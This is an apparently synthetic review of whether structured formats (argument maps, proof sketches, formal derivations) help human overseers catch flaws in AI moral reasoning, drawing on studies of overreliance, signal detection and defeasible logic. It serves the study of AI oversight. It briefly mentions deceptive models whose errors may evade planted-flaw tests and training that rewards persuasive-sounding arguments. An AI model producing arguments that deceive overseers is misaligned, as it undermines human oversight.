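# Do structured formal arguments help humans catch flawed machine moral reasoning?

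## What it means to catch a flaw in a moral argument

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) notes that people increasingly turn to them for moral advice and tend to credit them with moral expertise. The advice usually comes with reasons, and the overseer is the person who has to decide whether those reasons are good enough to act on.

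Overseers can't rely on software alone to catch flaws in moral arguments. A program can check a sum or run code, but *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that ethical justifications have no such rule-based verifier. Training a model to produce highly rated arguments also risks selecting for how the arguments sound.

A natural proposal is to let people keep judging the arguments but change the form in which they read them. By default, a chatbot gives a free-text explanation in ordinary prose. The same reasons could instead appear as an argument map, a diagram of boxes and lines that shows which claims support or oppose others. A proof sketch lists numbered premises and steps in ordinary language and identifies what each step rests on. A formal derivation is written in a logical language, and every step follows a stated rule, so a computer can check it.

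Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a structured format helps overseers catch more flaws in moral arguments or only makes them feel surer. The evidence comes from studies in neighbouring fields, which often measure something else, such as agreement or preference, so it helps to be exact about what catching a flaw involves.

### One argument in four formats

Take an invented case. A clinic's tests show that a patient has a cancer that nobody can cure. Before the tests she told a nurse that she wanted to hear the result, whatever it was, and the nurse wrote this in her notes. The staff give the notes to an AI assistant and ask whether to tell her. It replies in free text:

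> The clinic should not disclose the diagnosis. Learning it would severely distress the patient, and so would harm her. Doctors should not harm their patients.

The argument has two flaws. It treats the duty not to harm as having no exceptions, but surgeons cut people open and chemotherapy makes them ill. It also omits the patient's request to be told. Neither flaw settles what the clinic should do, because someone might still defend waiting a week on better grounds.

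Argument maps follow conventions that Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, set out for teachers. The conclusion goes at the top. Below it, a green area holds each reason, with a separate white box for every premise inside, so that premises which need each other sit together. Objections are red. Square brackets mark a claim that the original text left unstated. Without the colours, the clinic argument looks like this:

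```
The clinic's doctors ought not to disclose the diagnosis.
└─ supported by (both premises together)
   ├─ Disclosing the diagnosis would harm the patient.
   │  └─ supported by (both premises together)
   │     ├─ Disclosure would cause the patient severe distress.
   │     └─ [Severe distress is a harm.]
   └─ Doctors ought not to harm their patients.
```

The claim in brackets comes from two rules of thumb. Under the Rabbit Rule, named for the rabbit that can't come out of an empty hat, every term in a conclusion must appear in a premise. "Harm" appears in the intermediate conclusion but not in the stated premise about distress, so another premise must supply it. Under the Holding Hands Rule, any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise, so the missing premise has to mention severe distress as well. The rules work well, but they recover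 only what the conclusion needs, so they give a mapper no reason to add the patient's request, which counts against the conclusion.

As a proof sketch:

1. Disclosing the diagnosis would cause the patient severe distress. (Premise)
2. Whatever causes a patient severe distress harms the patient. (Premise)
3. Disclosing the diagnosis would harm the patient. (From 1 and 2)
4. Doctors ought not to do anything that harms a patient. (Premise)
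5. The clinic's doctors ought not to disclose the diagnosis. (From 3 and 4)

In the formal derivation, *d* stands for disclosing the diagnosis. S(x) means that doing x causes the patient severe distress, H(x) that it harms her, and F(x) that her doctors are forbidden to do it. ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then".

```
1  S(d)                  premise
2  ∀x (S(x) → H(x))      premise
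3  S(d) → H(d)           from 2, putting d for x
4  H(d)                  from 1 and 3
5  ∀x (H(x) → F(x))      premise
6  H(d) → F(d)           from 5, putting d for x
7  F(d)                  from 4 and 6
```

This derivation is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. If all distressing acts are harmful, all harmful acts are forbidden, and disclosure is distressing, then disclosure is forbidden. A proof checker, which tests each line against the rules, would accept all seven lines. But the argument is not sound, because soundness also requires true premises, and line 5 is false. For example, an operation that leaves a wound harms the patient in some sense but is not forbidden.

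The missing request is even harder to find this way. Adding R(d), "the patient asked for d", as a premise changes nothing, because in classical logic an extra premise never takes a conclusion away. The checker finds a problem only if someone also adds a rule such as ∀x (R(x) → ¬F(x)), that doctors may do what the patient asks. Disclosure is then both forbidden and not forbidden, a contradiction that software can detect. A more careful author would have put an exception into line 5, so that harmful acts are forbidden *unless an exception applies*. The derivation would then stall until someone supplied the premise that no exception applies to disclosure. The request would probably come up at that point, but in both cases a person has to think of it.

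Formal ethics can still be useful. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for writing ethical and legal theories in logic so that a computer can test them, and its cases include the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle. A computer check helps with arguments as long as Gewirth's, where a gap between steps is easy to miss, but the problem in the clinic was not in the steps.

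### Five kinds of flaw

Moral arguments go wrong in more ways than these two, and a proof checker deals with few of them.

| Kind of flaw | A version from the clinic | Would a proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False factual premise | The assistant predicts severe distress, but the patient already suspects the diagnosis and is calm about it. | No |
| Doubtful moral premise | Doctors ought never to do anything that harms a patient. | No |
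| Bad inference | Whatever harms the patient is forbidden. Silence would not harm her. So silence is permitted. | Yes |
| Shifting word meaning | "Harm" means distress in one premise and wrongful injury in another. | Only if each meaning has its own symbol |
| Omitted consideration | The patient asked to be told. | No |

(The inference about silence is bad because silence might be forbidden for some other reason, for instance that it deceives her.)

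The kinds of flaw in the table can overlap. If "harm" covers any distress, the premise that doctors ought never to harm is false. If it covers only wrongful injury, the premise is fine, but the step from distress to harm fails. So one overseer may object to a doubtful moral premise and another to a word that changes meaning, and both have found the same flaw. Anyone scoring their answers has to allow for both descriptions.

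In an older scheme, the philosopher Trudy Govier asks whether an argument's premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give sufficient grounds for it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) use these tests in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* to score how well language models defend their moral verdicts under questioning, whatever the verdict. A premise fails the test of acceptability if it is a false factual claim or a doubtful principle. An argument that omits a consideration usually fails the test of sufficient grounds, because its premises can all be true and relevant without being enough to support the conclusion.

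Both of the clinic's flaws have appeared in real model output. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) reports hand-labelled errors in how InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, explained when it is all right to break a rule. The explanation got the facts wrong in 7.43% of cases; for example, one treated a girl who cut a queue to say thank you as disrespectful. Some explanations overlooked people affected by the act, such as those who had to wait longer. Others were too dogmatic, saying that children shouldn't cannonball even when there was no art class to disturb. Current models are far more capable, but an overseer still needs to know to look for such errors.

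### Knowing that an argument is flawed

To count the flaws that people catch, an experimenter has to know which arguments are flawed. In ethics that can seem impossible. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. They think this is mostly a mistake because, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about the verdict, and there is no neutral way to reduce their disagreement to one right answer. They would rather test whether a model is consistent and whether each step of its justification holds up.

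That shift makes the overseer's task measurable. Two doctors can disagree about whether to tell the patient and still agree that the assistant ignored her request. A study needs people to agree only about the argument, and it can get that agreement in roughly three ways.

One way to get an argument with a known flaw is to plant the error. Experimenters start from an argument that reviewers accept and damage it in a chosen place. In the clinic example, they could delete the sentence about the patient's request, or change "usually ought not" to "ought not". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and science in *FindTheFlaws*. They had GPT-4 corrupt worked solutions to theorem problems and then checked every result by hand, which reduced 187 candidate questions to 95. For a set of graduate-level science questions, they asked experts to write errors subtle enough to fool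 a non-expert, but with a clear first wrong step. They acknowledge that planted errors may not resemble the ones a deceptive model would produce. With moral arguments, the original may also have flaws that reviewers missed, and an overseer who correctly objects to one of those will be marked as raising a false alarm.

The alternative is to have experts mark the flaws in arguments that models wrote. Recchia and colleagues had at least two specialists review every sentence of a set of such arguments. When a sentence had two reviewers, it counted as flawed only if both objected to it, and as ambiguous if just one did. In surgical medicine, 479 of 2,383 sentences, about one in five, were ambiguous. Ethicists are unlikely to agree more often than surgeons and general practitioners do, so a moral version of the dataset would probably lose even more of its sentences.

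Checking moral answers for inconsistency requires little or no view about ethics. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave a model three variants of the same moral scenario, all within one school of thought such as deontology (the view that right action means following moral rules). AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or forbidden. The researchers then compared the answers in pairs. Across three fairly small models, the share of pairs with contradictions ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the method can't identify which. It also misses bad arguments that are consistent across the variants.

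Some consistency tests also rely on hidden moral assumptions. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) lists five reproductive and cross-species procedures from least to most controversial, starting with ordinary in vitro fertilisation, and counts it as an error if a model prohibits a milder procedure but allows a more extreme one. Those two answers are inconsistent only to someone who accepts the ranking.

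### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

The simplest measure of how well an overseer catches flaws is the hit rate, the share of flawed arguments that the overseer flags. It is nearly useless on its own, because an overseer who objects to every argument scores 100%. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of good arguments that the overseer wrongly flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two. Imagine that every argument gives the overseer some feeling of wrongness, stronger on average for flawed arguments but varying from one to the next. The overseer objects when the feeling passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and so captures discrimination, how well the overseer separates flawed from good. If the feelings follow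 bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. Here are two made-up formats:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Correct verdicts, if half the arguments are flawed | 80% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 |

Readers of format B catch more flaws mainly because they are more suspicious, and they are worse at telling flawed arguments from good ones. If readers of format A lowered their threshold for calling an argument flawed until they too wrongly flagged 40% of good arguments, by the same formula they would catch about 92% of flaws, more than readers of B do. A clinic might still prefer B to A as the two stand. If flawed and good arguments are equally common, B does less harm overall once a missed flaw is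 more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But in that case the clinic would do better still to keep format A and tell readers to be stricter.

A change of format can shift the rejection threshold alone, and this happens outside toy examples. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. With no account of the checking, the models caught 99% of the errors and wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations. With the most elaborate account, they caught all the errors and wrongly rejected 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, yet d′ hardly moved (2.42 against 2.68). The models rejected more recommendations but were no worse at telling good from bad. Because the checkers were machines and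 always had the evidence against each bad recommendation in view, the result is no guide to how people would judge a moral argument.

An overseer may sense that something is wrong with an argument but blame the wrong step, so localisation, which means pointing to the step where the flaw lies, needs its own measure. Recchia and colleagues compared detection and localisation in people. On difficult medical questions, a single clinician correctly judged whether a model's answer was right 58% of the time, but named the recorded error in only 34% of the flawed answers. For programmers judging arguments about code, the figures were 92% and 60%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Still, the lower figures matter more to a clinic that wants to correct the advice rather than just discard it.

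Calibration is the match between how sure overseers are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated doctor is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety should be correct. Confidence helps identify mistakes only if it is lower when the overseer is wrong. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, so nobody could have used its confidence to pick out the mistakes. People may do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the judgements people held with high confidence after a debate were more reliable than those they held with less confidence.

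Overseers may also show belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A doctor who thinks that grave news does more harm than good may miss the flawed premise that doctors ought never to harm. A doctor who believes in full disclosure will find the flaw at once, but might have objected just as quickly to a flawless argument for withholding the news. An experiment therefore needs both good and bad arguments for conclusions that each participant likes, and both kinds for conclusions that they dislike. Otherwise a high hit rate may only mean that participants disagreed with the flawed arguments' conclusions. Recchia and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in code review, where programmers and models often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right answer.

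All this takes more data than one might expect. Suppose one format has a true hit rate of 70% and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed arguments judged in each format must be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula assumes independent judgements, but one reader's verdicts are correlated because some readers are sharper than others. With ten flawed arguments per reader and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one reader's verdicts, the requirement rises to about 550 judgements, or 55 readers, per format. Differences in discrimination can be much harder to detect. By the standard large-sample approximation, detecting the difference in d′ between formats A and B would take roughly 3,000 judgements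 of flawed arguments and 3,000 of good ones in each format. Small studies that report "no difference between formats" have often had too few judgements to detect one.

### The search for a direct experiment

Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to December 2026 found no experiment that measures how many flaws people catch in machine-made moral arguments presented in different formats. The searches could have missed a study published only in a psychology or medical journal.

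Several experiments test how people respond to moral advice, but not whether they catch flaws in the argument for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Some saw ChatGPT's argument for the advice and others saw only the recommendation. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 70% of those who saw the argument thought it right to push, against 77% of those who didn't, a difference well within chance. When it advised against pushing, the figures were 27% and 23%. Yet among those who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with the argument and 3.49 without. The arguments seem to have made the advice more plausible without making it any more or less persuasive. They dated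 from December 2022 and had no deliberately planted flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have spotted one, but it is some evidence against the idea that people weigh the reasons they are given.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also measures persuasion. About a third of the participants reversed their verdict on a trolley problem after reading a model's counterargument, but they could have been gullible or right to change their minds. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the 230 participants preferred the models' justifications to human ones in morally complex cases, but people can easily prefer a flawed argument. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), participants read explanations of a robot's moral verdict and then predicted its next one. That tests whether they understood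 the robot's principle, but not whether they could spot a flaw in it.

The study closest to a direct test did not involve moral reasoning. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 204 people either logic puzzles or visual puzzles. Each puzzle came with a model's reasoning, shown as an interactive argument map or as text with the same content. Five of the fifteen pieces of reasoning led to a wrong answer. On the logic puzzles, people with the map ended up following the wrong reasoning less often than people with the text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard questions. On the visual puzzles, the map made people reject more of the correct reasoning.

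The logic-puzzle result is encouraging but not overwhelming. 57 people with maps and 50 with text each judged five flawed items, so the 285 and 250 judgements are not independent. Participants did not have to say where the reasoning failed. In the puzzles of this type that Wang and colleagues examined beforehand, the typical fault was a wrong conclusion from correct evidence. That is a bad inference, the only kind of flaw in the clinic table that a proof checker would catch anyway.

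## Theoretical reasons to expect structure to help or to mislead

The argument maps that Wang and colleagues tested helped people with logic puzzles but made them reject good reasoning about visual puzzles more often. To guess whether structure would help with moral arguments, we need some idea of how it affects readers. Psychologists, philosophers and teachers of reasoning have proposed several mechanisms by which it could help or mislead them, most of which are plausible.

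### Finding the parts that belong together

Someone reading a long argument in prose has to remember earlier claims and connect them to reasons and objections that may be pages away, while also judging the argument. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) treats this as a burden on working memory. In an argument map, someone has already laid out the connections. Students in the study recalled more of an argument straight after studying a map, but that doesn't show they were better at noticing bad reasons.

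Thirty claims, the size of one of the arguments in those experiments, make 435 pairs, and in principle any pair might be related. A tree-shaped map leaves only 29 relations to look at, because each claim below the conclusion has one line upwards. Readers of prose don't have to consider all 435 pairs either, since words like "because" and "but" rule most of them out, provided the writer used them well. For three sentences about a clinic, a map saves the reader almost no work. If working memory is what matters, the benefit of a map should grow with the length of the argument.

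*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains how two formats can hold the same information but differ in how easy they are to use. Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could reconstruct each from the other. The two are computationally equivalent only if every inference that is quick and easy in one is also quick and easy in the other. Diagrams mainly make it easier to find information, because they group related items together, and to recognize it. Larkin and Simon expected them to have much less effect on inference. So an argument map may help an overseer see that two premises about harm are meant to work together, but leave it about as hard to judge whether anything follows from them.

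Recognition also depends on the reader. In the paper's example, a logician shown A and A → B "sees" B, while physics students who haven't learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless. A formal derivation could therefore be the clearest format for a logician but the worst for a nurse who hasn't studied logic.

### Hidden premises and separate steps

Readers can't object to a premise they haven't noticed. Reasoning Lab, which publishes tutorials on argument mapping, tells students that a thorough map must state every hidden premise, and calls this one of the biggest challenges in mapping. The clinic assistant's argument relied on the unstated premise that severe distress is a harm. If a map gives that premise its own box, a reader might question it.

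Separate boxes also make it easier to see which parts of an argument an objection undermines. Davies and colleagues note that when one premise fails, the reason it belongs to fails too, but the other reasons for the conclusion are unaffected. They say that students reading prose often count blunders instead and decide that the side with the most outrageous ones must be wrong. This is a mistake because one conclusive reason is enough to establish a conclusion, even if the other reasons given for it are bad.

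Checking one step at a time is safe for deduction, because an argument made of valid steps is itself valid. But a set of probable premises can be much less likely to be true together than each premise is alone. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A reader who approves every line in turn could end up much too confident in the whole argument.

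### What it costs to check

People often accept wrong advice from an AI system even when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is a choice, if not always a conscious one: people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple formula, which is cruder than their account, captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

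q × h × L > c,

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, h the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. A better format could raise h or lower c. As models improve, q falls, and if it falls tenfold then checking has to become ten times cheaper to stay worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its proposed path went through a wall. Highlighting the path on the maze did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest ones. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid 50 cents per correct answer instead of one cent.

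Their second study comes close to testing format alone. Some people saw the path highlighted, and others read the same path as directions ("left, left, up, right"). In medium and large mazes, people who read the directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

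The highlighted path was drawn on the maze itself, while readers of the directions had to match each step to the maze. This result therefore doesn't show that diagrams are better than words in general. A map of the clinic's argument is separate from the evidence, which is in the patient's notes, in English. Most overseers may have to translate the map's logical symbols to check them against those notes.

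Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Of the 29 published results they list, five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no such gain could clearly be credited to the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were trying to explain existing results.

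Fok and Weld also borrow a distinction from research on groups. Some tasks, such as a Sudoku, have an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. Other tasks call for a judgement of value, and there may be nothing to demonstrate. A moral verdict is usually a judgement of value, but an overseer can verify parts of the argument for it, such as whether a step follows or whether the patient asked to be told. On their account, structure should help with those parts but do little for the verdict as a whole.

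Some evidence suggests that layout alone adds little. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote model explanations as numbered steps and measured how well language models acting as raters then told right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores moved by between −0.047 and +0.037, in no consistent direction. When the rewriting added a stronger model's warnings about particular claims, scores on factual questions rose in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.086. Because language models don't get tired or bored, the result is better evidence about the effect of missing information than about the effort that a good layout might save a person.

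### What translation can lose

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues on economic grounds that whoever writes an argument should also structure it, because the writer does this work once, whereas every reader of an unstructured argument has to repeat it. A language model can structure the argument with very little human effort, but the overseer then has to trust the model's translation as well as the argument itself.

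Translators must choose how to fill the gaps in an argument. W. W. Norton's *Implicit Premises*, a textbook section, advises students to add whatever closes the gap without committing the speaker to more than necessary. In its example, someone forecasts rain because a cold front is coming, and the missing premise could be that cold fronts usually bring rain or that they always do. *The Problem of Missing Premises* holds that nobody has settled how to identify an argument's missing premises.

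"Doctors should not harm their patients" has the same ambiguity. The proof sketch of the clinic's argument turned it into the claim that doctors should never do anything that harms a patient, which is false. The assistant may have meant only that doctors should usually avoid harm, in which case its conclusion should have included "probably". A reader who objects to the stricter claim has found a flaw, but the translation into a proof sketch may have introduced it.

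Translating an argument into formal terms can also move a flaw from an inference to a premise. For example, an argument might conclude that silence is permitted because harmful acts are forbidden and silence does no harm. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a translator who fills the gap will add the premise that whatever does no harm is permitted. A proof checker will accept the argument because it is now valid, and can't detect that the added premise is morally doubtful. This may be an improvement, since the premise is at least visible, but it means that a proof checker catches bad inferences only if the translator hasn't already repaired them.

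### Missing boxes and borrowed authority

Neither the prose version of the clinic's argument nor a map of it mentions the patient's request. The map is worse than the prose only if a diagram that looks complete discourages people from looking for what it leaves out.

Fok and Weld illustrate the difficulty with a maze that has three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest path. The AI names an exit and draws the path to it. Even if that path is valid, it doesn't help much, because the answer also depends on the paths to the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they didn't test this. In moral reasoning, the equivalent would be to present the best case for telling the patient alongside the best cases for waiting and for saying nothing.

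Structure might give an argument undue authority if people mistake neatness for quality. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could over-trust wrong model outputs that came with helpful-looking visualisations. Davies and colleagues, who teach argument mapping, suspect that prose can mislead in the same way, because dense paragraphs give an "impressionistic sense of rigor" that a badly made map would destroy. Later sections cover experiments on rigorous appearance in argument diagrams and in mathematics.

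*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that only make it look more authoritative or complete. Two experiments fit that distinction. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on an AI system more when it explained its answers than when they had only the source document. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations identified the relevant evidence and how it bore on the answer, and people followed wrong advice no more than they did without an explanation. A formal derivation with a green tick from a proof checker could be either kind of cue. It makes the answer easier to check for people who can read logic, but for everyone else it mostly makes the answer look more authoritative.

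### Reasons that lose, and reasons that vanish

These points would also apply to an argument about tax law or bridge design. Ethics adds its own difficulty, because many moral reasons don't work like the premises of a proof.

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Each always counts, but another can outweigh it, so it might be right to act unjustly if that would save Holland from flooding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* notes that Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered. If Ross is right, harm always counts against an act but doesn't always make it forbidden. The clinic's derivation reaches its conclusion only if every harmful act is forbidden. If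 harm merely counts against an act, someone still has to weigh the distress against the request.

A list of steps is poorly suited to weighing reasons against each other. An argument map is better because it can show reasons on both sides, but its boxes are the same size for trivial and serious reasons.

Jonathan Dancy goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, arguing that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason for the opposite. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons vary in the same way. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

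Ross and Dancy would disagree about the clinic case even if both wanted to tell the patient her result. For Ross, her distress still counts against telling her, but her request outweighs it. Dancy could say that, once she has asked to hear the result whatever it is, her distress is no longer a reason for silence. On a map of the argument for silence, Ross would put her request as an objection to the conclusion, while Dancy would put it as an objection to the link between her distress and the conclusion. A mapping convention that allows only the first kind of objection would misrepresent Dancy's view.

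Dancy also doubts that ordinary moral remarks are arguments. He reads "That is stealing, and therefore wrong" as "that is stealing, and wrong for that reason", with no general principle behind it, rather than as an inference with the hidden premise that stealing is always wrong. A mapper who adds that premise will credit the speaker with a principle they may never have held.

One reply is to keep the principle and add exceptions, such as "keep your promises unless you promised something immoral or promised under duress." Dancy answers that this adds conditions without adding reasons. The promise is your reason to do what you promised, and the absence of duress only allows it to be a reason.

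### Logics that allow exceptions

Logicians have a way to build that difference in. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, deal with reasons that conflict, reasons that outrank others and reasons that undercut others. John Horty's 2012 book bases such a theory on default logic, whose rules hold normally rather than always. Logics of this kind are called defeasible, because new information can defeat a conclusion. A version for the clinic might look like this:

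```
Rule 1  If x would severely distress the patient, normally don't do x.
Rule 2  If the patient asked for x, normally do x.
Rule 3  Rule 2 outranks rule 1.
```

Given only the distress, the conclusion is not to disclose. Add the request, and the conclusion flips. Unlike in classical logic, an extra premise has taken a conclusion away, which is how Ross's duties behave. To get Dancy's version, replace rule 3:

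```
Rule 3*  If the patient asked to hear x whatever it was, set rule 1 aside.
```

The distress now stops counting as a reason, rather than being outweighed. If there is no third rule of either kind, rules 1 and 2 conflict. Horty develops two ways to handle this conflict, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. One accepts both that the doctors ought to disclose and that they ought not to. The other, more cautious way draws only the conclusions that hold however the conflict is resolved.

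This answers part of Dancy's challenge, because reasons can change their force from case to case and still follow general rules that a computer can apply. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Väyrynen, 2004) likewise concludes that appeals to default reasons can't uniquely support particularism. But somebody still has to think of rule 3*, and of every other circumstance that might switch a reason on or off. Dancy sees no reason to believe that moral thought depends on having such a list.

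Default logic may even make an overseer's job harder in one respect. In classical logic, a rule with an exception clause yields no conclusion until someone rules the exceptions out. In default logic, the rule applies unless the premises establish an exception, so an assistant that left out the request would reach its conclusion without any warning.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

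Suppose a surgeon wants to amputate a gangrenous leg to save a patient's life. One could argue that amputation harms the patient, that doctors ought never to harm a patient, and that the surgeon must therefore let the patient die. The argument is valid, and the right response is to reject the second premise.

Someone who thinks a valid argument's conclusion is false can reasonably doubt its premises, because validity doesn't oblige anyone to accept them. The premises together can't be more probable than the conclusion they entail, so anyone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false can give at most a 1% chance that all the premises are true. Dancy's counterexamples to moral principles work in the same way.

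John Rawls made this into a general method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with principles and with considered judgements about cases, and revise either in light of the other until the two agree, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He excluded from considered judgements those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems unacceptable can look just like belief bias. Suppose two overseers reject the argument about the leg for this reason. One correctly says that the premise about harm is false, while the other wrongly says that the conclusion doesn't follow. Only a test of whether they can locate the flaw would tell them apart. A proof sketch might help a reader who rejects the conclusion, because it gives them a short list of premises that might be false. But a reader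 who thinks that a valid proof has to be accepted might feel pressured to accept the conclusion.

### Predictions

The mechanisms suggest different results for different flaws. The table applies to long arguments, readers without training in logic, and translations that neither repair the flaw nor add new ones. Readers of the formal derivation also see a proof checker's verdict. The last three columns give the expected change in hit rate compared with free text.

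| Kind of flaw | Free text | Argument map | Proof sketch | Formal derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False factual premise | Caught by readers who know the facts | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Lower: the claim becomes a symbol |
| Doubtful moral premise | Often missed if unstated | Higher | Highest: the wording shows whether the rule has exceptions | Lower |
| Bad inference | Often missed if the conclusion is welcome | Higher | Higher | Highest: the checker finds it |
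| Shifting word meaning | Often missed | Higher if the two uses sit together | Little change | Lower if one symbol covers both meanings, much higher if each has its own |
| Omitted consideration | Caught only by readers who think of it | No change, or higher if the map has an empty space for objections | Slightly lower | Lower |

For an argument as short as the clinic's, the map and the proof sketch should make almost no difference. If a format raised the hit rate equally for all five flaws, none of these mechanisms would explain it well. The most likely cause would be that people had become more suspicious in general, which would also raise the false-alarm rate. The predictions about omitted considerations are the least certain, because they depend on a guess that people stop looking once an argument seems complete.

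## Experiments that compare argument diagrams with prose

Several research groups have given some readers an argument in prose and others the same argument as a diagram. They measured what readers remembered, how strong or sound they found the argument, and whether they changed their minds. None of them planted flaws in some of the arguments and counted how often each set of readers could tell the flawed arguments from the intact ones. The results therefore test the predictions only indirectly, and some apparent improvements in judgement could actually be declines.

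### Remembering and understanding

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. Some read it as text and others as a map, in colour or in black and white. Those with a map did better on a test of memory but not on a test of comprehension.

In 2013 the same researchers published three more experiments. For the memory test, students saw a claim followed by "because" or "but" and had to fill in the reason or objection from the argument they had studied. These are the average scores that Dwyer and colleagues report for the first two experiments, converted to percentages of the maximum:

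| Argument | When tested | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can think, 30 claims, studied in a lecture hall | At once | 21% | 28% |
| Computers can think, 30 claims, studied alone | At once | 15% | 22% |
| Aggression is biologically caused, 30 claims | At once | 32% | 45% |
| The same | A week later | 26% | 32% |
| Aggression is biologically caused, 50 claims | At once | 22% | 27% |
| The same | A week later | 16% | 17% |

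The map helped at first, but after a week the remaining advantage could have been due to chance. If maps work by relieving working memory, they should help more with longer arguments, but the map improved recall by 13 percentage points for 30 claims and only 5 for 50. Dwyer and colleagues found no reliable difference between those two gains, but there is no sign that the gain grows with length. Perhaps 50 claims are too many to study in fifteen minutes in any format. The students also had to hand back the argument before the test, whereas an overseer can keep looking at it, so better recall matters less to an overseer.

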